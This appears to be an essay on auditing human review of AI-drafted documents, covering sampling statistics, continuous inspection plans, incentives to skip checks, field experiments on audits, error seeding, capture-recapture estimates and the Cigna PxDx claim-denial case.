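In an extreme case, all 40 defects in a month's drafts are in two documents, each with 20 invented citations. The overall rate is still 1%, but an audit of ten whole documents misses both bad ones 90% of the time, compared with 13% if the defects were spread at random. The auditor has checked 200 citations, but the sample is more like ten independent observations. Ten clean documents support only the conclusion that fewer than about 26% of documents contain an error.

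Real clustering probably lies between these extremes. Survey statisticians correct for it by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of items per cluster and *r* measures how alike the items in a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 citations per document and a modest *r* of 0.1, the 200 citations provide about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the limit after a clean audit rises to about 4.3%.

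Drawing one citation from each of the 200 documents avoids most of this problem, and in the extreme case it would be certain to hit both bad documents. However, the auditor has to open 200 documents and won't notice omissions. One compromise is to audit a few documents in full and take single citations from many others.

### Looking for widespread failures

Small samples are much more useful when the failure is common. In the running example, reviewers under bare sign-off skip the real check for half of the documents. If a log or other record lets an auditor tell which ones, a process audit of ten random documents will find at least one skipped check 99.9% of the time. The auditor would learn little from the same ten documents about a 1% error rate in citations.

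*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to audit AI companies that relies on this advantage. Auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research, such as a new training method, in a meeting of up to about 90 minutes. The staff would have to explain the work without help from an AI system. If they couldn't, the company would pause any release that depends on the work until they could.

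The proposal gives the number of audits needed to find at least one failure, assuming that auditors select work at random and that failures are unrelated. The table repeats those figures and adds a column for 95% and a row for a failure rate of 1%, both calculated with the formula above.

| Failure rate | 50% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
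| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits per quarter a modest budget, and it is enough if staff fail to understand 25% of their own work. At lower failure rates, they rely more on warning signs to choose cases but keep some audits random so that trends remain meaningful. Their assumption that failures are unrelated is doubtful, because one overstretched team may fail to understand everything it produces. In that case, it is safer to spread the 17 audits over many teams than over three.

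They also have a rule against dropping awkward cases. Auditors may decide after some preparation not to go ahead with a case they picked themselves, but they must carry out every audit selected at random. Without such a rule, auditors could skip the longest or most technical documents, and the sample would no longer be random.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

An organisation may also want to use the audit to decide whether to accept a whole batch of work. Manufacturers use acceptance sampling for this. An inspector draws a sample from the batch, or lot, and counts the defective items. The lot passes if the count is no higher than a limit fixed in advance, called the acceptance number.

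The main international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition, which replaced the 1999 version in January. ISO says it also applies to records and administrative procedures. The standard assumes a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process, so an organisation should audit teams separately if they use different AI tools. Its switching rules require tighter inspection when quality falls, and allow the inspector to check less or skip some randomly chosen batches when quality stays good.

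Any such plan can reject a good lot (the producer's risk) or accept a bad one (the consumer's risk). NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the example of a plan that accepts a lot if at most 3 of 52 sampled items are defective. A lot with 2% defective items passes 98% of the time, one with 5% passes 74%, and one with 10% passes 22%. If the buyer considers 2% acceptable and 10% unacceptable, this plan protects the producer much better than the buyer.

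The next table applies the same calculation to the running example, treating each month's 4,000 citations as one lot. It compares a month when reviewers properly checked every document (0.2% defective) with one when nobody checked anything (1%). The calculation assumes that errors are unrelated and that the auditor finds all of them.

| Citations audited | Acceptance number | Properly checked month passes | Unchecked month passes |
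|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 67% | 13% |
| 200 | 1 | 94% | 40% |
| 500 | 2 | 92% | 12% |

If the organisation allows no errors in a sample of 200 citations, it wrongly rejects a third of the good months, but if it allows one, it passes 40% of the months in which nobody reviewed anything. Only a larger sample reduces both risks at once, but auditing 500 citations takes almost 19 hours.

The organisation should set the acceptance number before it sees the results. Otherwise a manager who has just found two errors will be tempted to decide that two is acceptable. It should also decide beforehand what happens to a rejected batch, normally a full recheck.

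### Dodge's continuous plan

Most organisations release documents one at a time and don't want to hold them until a batch is complete. Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan for continuous production in 1943. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Labs, describes it as designed for "belt" production of separate units. Applied to citations before release, one version would work as follows:

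1. Check every citation until 100 in a row are clean.
2. Then check a random 5% of citations.
3. At the next error, correct it and return to step 1.

The amount of checking thus adjusts to the quality of the work. Hryniewicz sets out the formulas. Let *p* be the share of bad items, *i* the required clean run and *f* the share checked while sampling. A period of full checking lasts on average

*u* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*) / (*p* × (1 − *p*)^*i*)

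items, and a period of sampling lasts on average *v* = 1/(*f* × *p*) items. Over time, the share checked is (*u* + *f* × *v*) / (*u* + *v*), which simplifies to

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*)^*i*)

With *i* = 100, *f* = 5% and 1% of items bad, full checking lasts for about 173 items and sampling lasts for 2,000, so the organisation checks about 13% of all items. When 5% of items are bad, clean runs of 100 are so rare that full checking lasts for about 3,360 items. Sampling then lasts for about 400, so the organisation checks about 90% of all items.

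If inspectors correct every error they find, the share of bad items that remains is *p* × (1 − *F*). When 5% of items start out bad, only about 0.5% remain, because the plan requires almost full checking. When 1% start out bad, 0.87% remain, so the plan removes few of them. The plan is meant to limit the average error rate in released work. With these settings the limit is about 1.5%, reached when about 2.5% of items start out bad, and the running example's 1% is already below that limit. Requiring 300 clean items in a row lowers the limit to about 0.5%, but the organisation then has to check about 52% of citations when 1% are bad.

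These results hold only if inspectors find every error. If they find only 80% of errors, some of the runs they count as clean will contain bad items. With the original settings and 5% of items bad, the share checked then falls from 90% to about 76%, and the rate of bad items released rises from 0.5% to about 2%.

Dodge also assumed statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as each item having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. AI-assisted work can easily break both conditions, for instance when a new model version changes the error rate or one author pastes in a list of invented cases.

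Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a higher one. Hryniewicz gives the formula as (1 − *f*)/(1 + *i* × *f*), which is about 16% with the settings used here, instead of 1.5%. Reaching that limit would require every item to be good during full checking and bad as soon as sampling began. An average of 19 bad items would then go out before the inspector drew one. Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this unrealistic, and another statistician compared it to an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. A milder version is plausible in an office, where authors who know that full checking has ended may take less care.

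A sudden but lasting rise in errors is a more common danger. If the error rate jumps to 5% during sampling, about 400 citations pass on average before an inspector draws a bad one. That is two days' work for an organisation that releases ten documents a day. Returning to full checking after a single error is also disruptive. In 1951 Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, published a version that returns to full checking only if a second error turns up within a set number of items. Another of their versions also checks the four items after the first error, to guard against a sudden decline in quality.

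### What an audit after release can't do

Acceptance sampling and Dodge's plan can stop bad work from being released, but an audit after release may find an error only after someone has acted on it. A judge may already have relied on an invented case, or a claimant sent a wrong figure in a benefits letter may have missed the deadline to appeal. A correction helps later readers but may not reverse what earlier readers did. Bodkin and colleagues raise the same concern about AI research, where a flaw that reaches a trained model may require costly retraining and may never be discovered.

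The audit also misses most escaped errors. Of the 24 that get through each month under bare sign-off, a 5% sample contains about one. The other 23 stay in circulation unless the organisation responds to each error it finds by rechecking related work, starting with documents by the same author or reviewer. Where a single error could lead to someone losing their home or liberty, the organisation has to check documents before releasing them.

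## Whether the prospect of an audit makes reviewers check

If reviewers in the running example checked every document properly because they expected a 5% audit, 8 errors would get through each month instead of 24. The audit itself finds only about one error, so it is worth having mainly for its effect on reviewers who expect it.

### When skipping stops paying

Consider a reviewer who cares only about their own time. Skipping a check always saves time, while the penalty comes only if the auditor draws the document and notices that nobody checked it. Skipping stops paying when

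*a* × *d* × *P* > *T*

Here *a* is the chance that the auditor draws the document, *d* is the chance that the audit then exposes the skipped check, and *T* is the number of working hours saved by skipping it. *P* is the penalty, measured as the number of working hours the reviewer would give up to avoid it.

The two kinds of audit differ in *d*, the chance that an audit exposes a skipped check. For a process audit, *d* is 1 if the records are good enough to expose every skipped check. At a 5% audit rate, the penalty for skipping one 45-minute check then has to be worth 0.75 / 0.05 = 15 hours to deter a reviewer. An outcome audit can expose a skipped check only if the document contains a defect. If each document has 20 citations and 1% of citations are defective, about 18% of documents (1 − 0.99^20) contain a defect. The penalty then has to be worth about 82 hours, or roughly two working weeks.

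| Audit rate | Penalty needed, process audit | Penalty needed, outcome audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 hours | 82 hours |
| 10% | 7.5 hours | 41 hours |
| 20% | 3.75 hours | 21 hours |

Even a penalty of 82 hours is too low, because careful reviewers also miss errors. In the example, about 4% of properly checked documents still contain a defect. If the organisation penalises every defect the auditor finds, checking lowers the chance of a penalty after an audit only from 18% to 4%, so the required penalty rises to about 105 hours. A careful reviewer with 20 documents a month would receive that penalty about once every two years, which few organisations could defend.

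Habitual skippers are easier to catch. If a reviewer skips the checks on all 20 documents in a month, the auditor has a 64% chance of drawing at least one of them, and after three such months the chance is about 95%. But a fixed penalty may still not deter them. Suppose the penalty is equivalent to 20 hours of the reviewer's time a month, however many skipped checks the auditor finds. A reviewer who skips one check saves 45 minutes and faces an expected penalty of one hour, but a reviewer who skips all 20 saves 15 hours and faces an expected penalty of about 13, so is better off skipping them. The organisation can prevent this by examining the reviewer's other documents as soon as an audit finds one skipped check, and making the penalty depend on the total number skipped.

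Making the reviewer redo the skipped work is sensible but not enough, because the reviewer loses only the time they saved, and only if the auditor catches them. Bodkin and colleagues propose stronger consequences for AI companies whose staff repeatedly fail to explain their own research. The unit responsible would lose its authority to release work and have to roll back affected releases. An office reviewer might well give up more than 15 hours to keep the right to release documents without a colleague's approval.

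The formula describes reviewers who calculate whether checking is worthwhile. But many reviewers check because they consider it their job, and others skip a document because they are tired. Those who do calculate use the audit rate they believe in, so audits can deter them from skipping checks only if they know that audits happen.

### Why a log and an audit work better together

Under bare sign-off, a process auditor can examine only a signature, so *d* is close to zero and the organisation must rely on outcome audits, with their much larger penalties. A verification log raises *d* by giving the auditor specific entries to test. The log still needs to be audited, because reviewers risk nothing by inventing entries that nobody checks.

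The auditor has to check the entries against the sources. Suppose a reviewer has a chatbot fill in the log, which takes ten minutes instead of 45, and each of the 20 quoted passages has a one in ten chance of not appearing in its source. An auditor who only confirms that every row is complete won't detect the invented passages, so no penalty is large enough to deter the reviewer. Looking up 5 of the passages exposes at least one invented passage 41% of the time, and the penalty needed to deter the reviewer is then about 28 hours. Looking up all 20 raises the chance to 88% and lowers the penalty needed to about 13 hours.

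This test wouldn't work if a chatbot quoted only real passages. The auditor could then ask the reviewer to explain a few entries without notes, much as Bodkin and colleagues would question AI researchers.

It is also fairer to penalize a reviewer for an invented passage than for an error in the finished document. A careful reviewer can overlook a misrepresented case, but is unlikely to record a passage that isn't in the judgment. If the passage is real but doesn't support the claim, the reviewer may have misjudged it, and training is a better response than a penalty.

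### Roads in Java and factories in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from village road projects in Indonesia. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages that were each about to build a road with public money, typically around $8,800. The government's audit agency normally audited about 4% of such projects. Villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned before construction began that the agency would definitely audit theirs and present the findings at a village meeting.

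Olken measured the missing money separately from the audits. Engineers dug ten core samples from each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. He compared the estimated cost with the spending the village had reported. In villages with the normal audit rate, 27.7% of the reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is significant when the calculation includes smaller works such as culverts. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, the savings were more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

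The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to produce the effect. Auditors visited some villages during construction and the others only after the engineers had taken their measurements. Olken found no significant difference in the effect between the two groups.

Still, about a fifth of the money went missing in villages that were certain of an audit. The auditors reported problems in 90% of them, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts or badly kept ledgers, which don't prove theft. In the formula, *a* was 1 but *d* was much lower. *P* was also low for many officials because prosecutions were rare. Olken estimated that audits reduced the missing share to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years and had more to lose.

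Officials facing an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. If an audit covers only citations, reviewers might similarly keep a perfect log but stop looking for omissions.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but the average amount missing fell only slightly, and the drop could be due to chance. Less wage money went missing, probably because it was owed to villagers personally, but losses on materials did not fall. An organisation that relies on readers' complaints will probably hear about errors that hurt readers but little about other errors.

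The road auditors worked for the government, but polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who therefore had a strong incentive to please them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

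Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Auditors reported 93% of factories as compliant on airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks were over the limit. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a different choice of auditors doesn't explain the improvement.

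Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much the back-checks achieved by themselves. They argue that back-checks alone would be a weak incentive, because an auditor who wants the factory to hire them again still gains from a reputation for leniency.

The low fee probably mattered too. Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some readings. A review rule that allows ten minutes for a 45-minute check creates the same problem, and auditing the reviewers won't give them more time.

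### Inspections of audit firms

Financial auditing is more like document review. The PCAOB inspects US audit firms, but it doesn't assign inspections at random, so researchers need other comparisons. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that refused. Firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

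Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox reported in 2017 that when inspectors found more deficiencies in audit firms' audits of internal controls, the firms responded by issuing more adverse opinions on clients' controls, including at clients whose accounts were misstated. The firms also charged higher fees, presumably because they did more work.

Both studies suggest that inspections improve audits, but they rely on indirect signs of quality. A nervous auditor might also issue warnings that clients don't deserve. The PCAOB publishes reports on the firms it inspects and can fine them, pressure that few office teams face.

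### What carries over to an office

Olken's comparison group gives reason to doubt that a 5% audit rate would change much. Those villages already had about a 4% chance of an audit, and more than a quarter of the money still went missing. His experiment tested the effect of a guaranteed audit, and the Gujarat back-checks covered 20% of readings, so neither shows that a 5% rate would work. An organisation could start with a higher rate and lower it once reviewers have seen that the audits happen. In Indonesia, the auditors visited one village in each subdistrict early on, mainly to show that the threat was real.

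Both experiments dealt largely with deliberate misreporting. An official who pads an invoice knows it and can stop, but fear of an audit won't keep a careful reviewer from misunderstanding a judgment. Audits should therefore reduce skipped checks more than they reduce errors missed in checks that are done. Skipped checks are still most of the problem in the running example, where 20 of the 24 escaped errors are in documents that nobody checked.

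The audit arrangements used in Gujarat will probably transfer to AI review more easily than the size of their effect. The team being audited shouldn't choose the auditor or influence the auditor's pay, and a third person should occasionally repeat the auditor's checks.

### Having to justify a review

Laboratory experiments are closer to the task of checking a machine's output. In a flight simulation that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that their instruments were always right.

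The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed 3.92 of these six instructions on average, although the instruments would have shown them the mistake.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors of this kind when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result for 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but holding them accountable removed the difference.

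Accountability had a less clear effect on professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite this group's research when they predict that audits would lead AI researchers to understand their work better. The pilot study is weak support for that prediction, because a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more, whatever the experimenters do.

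The effect also depends on the kind of accountability. In a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their conclusions.

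Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, objects that people at work usually know their audience, but a reviewer can know the auditor well without knowing what the auditor will think of a particular citation. Wilkins also ran a small test of accountability without a supervisor in the room. Half of the 40 participants in a computer game expected an interview afterwards. They differed from the others in how they shared resources and in their scores, which suggests that accountability can affect people even when nobody is watching them.

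Asking people about their process, as Lerner and Tetlock prefer, doesn't always work best. In a ten-month tournament, organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning, but shared knowledge less effectively. Those who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their reasoning, and shared knowledge more effectively than those who answered only for their results. Accountability for results may work less well in an office, because reviewers, unlike forecasters, often never learn whether they were right. The tournament is still a reason not to judge reviewers by their logs alone.

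Reminding people that they are responsible may achieve little. In an experiment on choosing job applicants with an automated system, participants who learned about the system's errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility did not. Showing reviewers the errors found in last month's audit might therefore improve checking more than adding a stronger declaration of responsibility to the sign-off form.

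Research on AI-generated output also supports telling reviewers that somebody will look at their work. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz used six experiments to study why employees in service jobs deliberately leave AI output unchecked even when it contains systematic errors. They identify a lack of accountability for monitoring as the underlying cause. This finding doesn't establish how often auditors need to look.

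The flight simulations can't resolve that question either, and they may make accountability look more effective than it would be in an office. A pilot can confirm an instruction by glancing at an instrument, while checking a citation takes minutes of reading, so a reviewer saves more time by skipping the check. The most useful experiment for someone writing a review rule would randomly assign different audit rates to people who check AI drafts.

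### When monitoring lowers effort

Monitoring can also make people do less. In a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one player decided how much money to give a second player, who received double the amount. The second player could leave the choice open or impose a minimum in advance. Most people gave less when the other player imposed a minimum, and many of them said they felt distrusted. Similarly, a reviewer who used to read every source out of professional pride might complete the log and do nothing more.

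Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. They reported in 2012 that the hidden costs of control were smaller than in the original, and mostly too small to cancel out its benefits.

In a field experiment at a company's call centres, published in 2002, Daniel Nagin and colleagues varied how closely the employer seemed to monitor its staff. A significant share of employees cheated more when monitoring seemed weaker, but many others did not react. How employees responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

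The original game also differs from an audit in that giving money to the other player was a favour, whereas reviewing a document is part of the job. The second player chose to restrict a particular person, while a random draw covers everyone, so being selected doesn't imply suspicion. Including managers' own documents in the draw helps. Targeted audits are more likely to cause resentment, so the organisation should publish the criteria it uses to choose documents.

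Severe penalties can also keep errors from being corrected, because a reviewer who notices one after release will be reluctant to report it if doing so could cost them two weeks' pay. It is safer to reserve penalties for skipped checks and invented log entries, and to let reviewers report their own missed errors without punishment.

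## How to measure whether reviewers catch errors

Logs, second readers and audits produce counts of completed reviews and reported errors, but neither count shows what share of errors reviewers catch. Completed reviews show only that people finished the paperwork. A low error count can mean that the drafts were good or that reviewers missed the errors. If reviewers make four corrections in a month, they may have found 80% of 5 defects or 10% of 40.

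To measure whether reviewers catch errors, the organisation needs an estimate of how many errors the drafts contained. It can get one by planting known errors or by comparing what two reviewers found in the same document. Records of how people worked, such as the time they took, can't provide this estimate, but they can show when someone didn't really do a review.

### Planting known errors

Many countries test airport baggage screeners while they work. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was a test (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

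A projected gun endangers nobody, because it was never in the bag. A seeded error in a document is a real error until somebody takes it out, so the organisation has to plan the removal before it plants anything. One workable procedure is:

1. A coordinator who doesn't review documents collects realistic errors of each type, including omissions. Errors that auditors or readers found after release are the best models, because reviewers have already missed them once.
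2. When an author submits a draft, the coordinator saves the clean version and plants one error in a copy. A register that reviewers can't open records the place, the original wording and the seeded wording.
3. The reviewer checks the seeded copy as usual. Reviewers know that the organisation seeds some documents, but not which ones.
4. The coordinator compares the reviewer's log with the register and records whether the reviewer found the error.
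5. The coordinator shows the reviewer the error and restores the original wording. Somebody then checks the restored passage, which the reviewer has never seen.
6. Before release, software searches the final text for the seeded wording and blocks the document if it finds any. For an omission, it looks for the deleted passage instead. A second person also confirms that the original is back.

The last step is a separate safeguard, so it must work even if the coordinator forgets to restore anything. Seeding a copy of an old document and adding it to the reviewer's queue is safer when a leftover seed could do serious harm, as in court filings or medical letters. Some reviewers will recognise the document, but the copy is not awaiting release.

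### What 14 out of 20 means

If reviewers find 14 of 20 seeded errors, their estimated catch rate (the share of errors they find) is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%.

That is precise enough to rule out the 40% catch rate assumed for bare sign-off in the running example, but not to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 80%. If the true rate were 40%, reviewers would find 14 or more of 20 seeds less than 1% of the time. If they found 70 of 100 seeds, the interval would narrow to 60–79%.

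The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many errors the reviewers missed. If the same reviewers corrected 28 real errors that month, the drafts probably contained about 28 / 0.7 = 40, so the reviewers missed about 12. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 70% gives a range of 4 to 33 missed errors.

The estimated catch rate will be too high if the coordinator plants crude errors, such as a statistic of 140%, because reviewers will find nearly all of them. The coordinator should also spread the planted errors over many documents, because a reviewer who skips a document containing ten of them misses all ten. The coordinator should record results for each type of error in a separate column, because reviewers who find every invented source may still miss most of the misrepresented ones.

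### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

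Later experiments found the same effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most 10% of images contain a target. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that there is nothing to find. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

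Better AI drafts may make reviewers worse at finding the errors that remain. A reviewer who finds a false citation every day expects to find more, but may start to skim after 50 documents without an error.

Better drafts can still be safer overall. In Wolfe's experiment the miss rate rose fourfold, but targets became 50 times rarer, so people missed far fewer of them in total. In the running example, suppose that reviewers check every document and the defect rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, so the drafts contain 8 defects a month instead of 40. Even if the catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, about 5 errors escape instead of 8. The main danger is relying on a catch rate measured when drafts were worse, so the organisation should measure it again after every major change of AI tool.

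All of these experiments used images, and reading a judgment is a different task. A good verification log may offer some protection, because it makes the reviewer open every source instead of scanning the page for something odd. It won't help a reviewer who opens the right passage but doesn't notice that it contradicts the claim.

Seeding could counteract the effect by making errors less rare. Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter T among similar-looking Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. Mixing 50 test images, all containing a T, into 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed very rare. When students in another experiment had to look for both Ts and Os, test images containing only one of the letters didn't make them better at finding the other. Seeding only invented cases therefore probably won't make an organisation's reviewers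 better at noticing altered quotations.

Chen and Howe found less benefit from seeding when they compared it with double reading, in which two people search every image. In the seeding condition, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. In the more realistic of their two experiments, seeding led people to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, so they were no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Each condition had only 13 or 14 searchers, too few to rule out a modest benefit. False alarms also do less harm in citation review than in breast screening, since the reviewer only has to open a source and find that it is fine.

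Few organisations could plant enough errors to keep reviewers alert in this way. In the running example, raising the share of defective citations from 1% to 10% would take 360 planted errors a month. Planting 20 raises it only to 1.5%, which is enough to measure roughly how many errors reviewers catch but probably not enough to make them more attentive.

Other remedies have mostly had disappointing results. Becker and colleagues list several that did not remove the effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Rewards may help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when different targets earned different rewards than when all earned the same, although rarity still had more influence than reward.

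### Comparing two reviewers' findings

Where two people independently check the same material, the organisation can estimate what they missed without planting anything. Suppose Anna finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Ben found 8 of Anna's 12, so he seems to catch about two-thirds of all errors. If his 10 errors are two-thirds of the total, the total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, which leaves about one that neither found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting how many fish in a second catch carry the mark.

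The calculation assumes that the two reviewers are independent, so that Ben is equally likely to find an error whether or not Anna found it. In practice, some errors are easier to spot, and both reviewers find those. Their lists then overlap too much, and the estimate is too low.

For example, two reviewers might each have a 90% chance of finding each of 10 easy errors and a 30% chance of finding each of 10 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 12 errors, and 9 of those are on both lists. The formula gives 12 × 12 / 9 = 16 errors. Together the reviewers have found 15, so they seem to have missed only one, but they have actually missed five.

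Chen and Howe cite evidence from visual search that when one person misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Sharing results makes the formula underestimate missed errors even more. For example, if Ben copies Anna's list, the formula's estimate of missed errors is zero.

The estimate can also be too high. If Anna concentrates on quotations and Ben on figures, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. When two people do the same job, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, so it is safer to treat 15 as a minimum.

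The estimate is less certain when the error counts are small. With 6 shared errors instead of 8, the estimated total rises from 15 to 20, and the estimated number that both reviewers missed rises from one to four. Pooling results from many documents makes the estimate steadier. Someone also has to confirm that every listed item is a genuine error, because false alarms, which two reviewers seldom share, push the estimate up.

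### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Review software often records how long a document was open, which sources the reviewer opened and what they changed. An extreme value can be strong evidence that nobody did a real check, as at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors for denial. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds.

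Cigna's denials went out under a doctor's signature. One patient, himself a physician, received a letter saying that his $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. One case isn't enough to estimate how many denials were wrong. Appeals aren't enough either, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

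Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. In a longer reply, it said that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients had received care, and that it automatically paid 94% of the claims involved. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology without algorithms or AI, and said that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. Cigna (2023) defended the process again in a July press release.

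The 94% doesn't explain the 1.2-second average, which covers claims the doctors denied. The reply gives no other figure for how long a review takes. Cigna's best argument is that matching codes is a mechanical task that software can do alone. If so, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the company should not present the result as a doctor's decision.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide what is medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not reasonably read this to let an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". At that stage the court had to treat the patients' allegations as true, including the 1.2-second figure.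 It also found no evidence that claims from three of the six patients had gone through PxDx, and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on its use.

Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an algorithm. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that a group of patients asked a California federal court at the end of October to let them represent 3 million people. The California judge had set the trial for November 2027, so no court has yet decided whether the reported review times are accurate.

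### What happens when a trace becomes a target

Cigna kept monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases each doctor had cleared, according to ProPublica. For requests that needed approval in advance, early 2022 dashboards listed a handling time of four minutes, according to a later investigation republished by PNHP, a campaign group of US doctors. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said colleagues had told her they couldn't do these cases well in four minutes. Speed targets discourage checking, but reviewers can also easily meet a minimum review time without checking. The table shows how staff can game the common measures.

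| Trace | What it can expose | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | A review too short for anyone to have read the document | Leave the document open during lunch |
| Sources opened | Citations that nobody looked up | Click every link and close it again |
| Corrections made | Reviewers who never change anything | Swap words or move commas |
| Identical log entries | Text copied from one row or document to the next | Have a chatbot reword each entry |

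All four are better at showing that a check didn't happen than that it did. In the running example, a reviewer who approves 20 citations in two minutes has spent an average of six seconds on each, which is too short to open a source and find a passage. But a reviewer who takes 45 minutes may have spent some of that time on something else, so the longer time doesn't prove careful reading.

Reviews are harder to fake when the organisation looks at several traces together, such as time spent and sources opened. A 45-minute review with no sources opened looks odd, and so does one with 20 sources opened within a minute. The organisation can use such patterns to choose documents for a targeted audit. It shouldn't set a quota for any trace, because staff will then try to meet the quota instead of checking the document.

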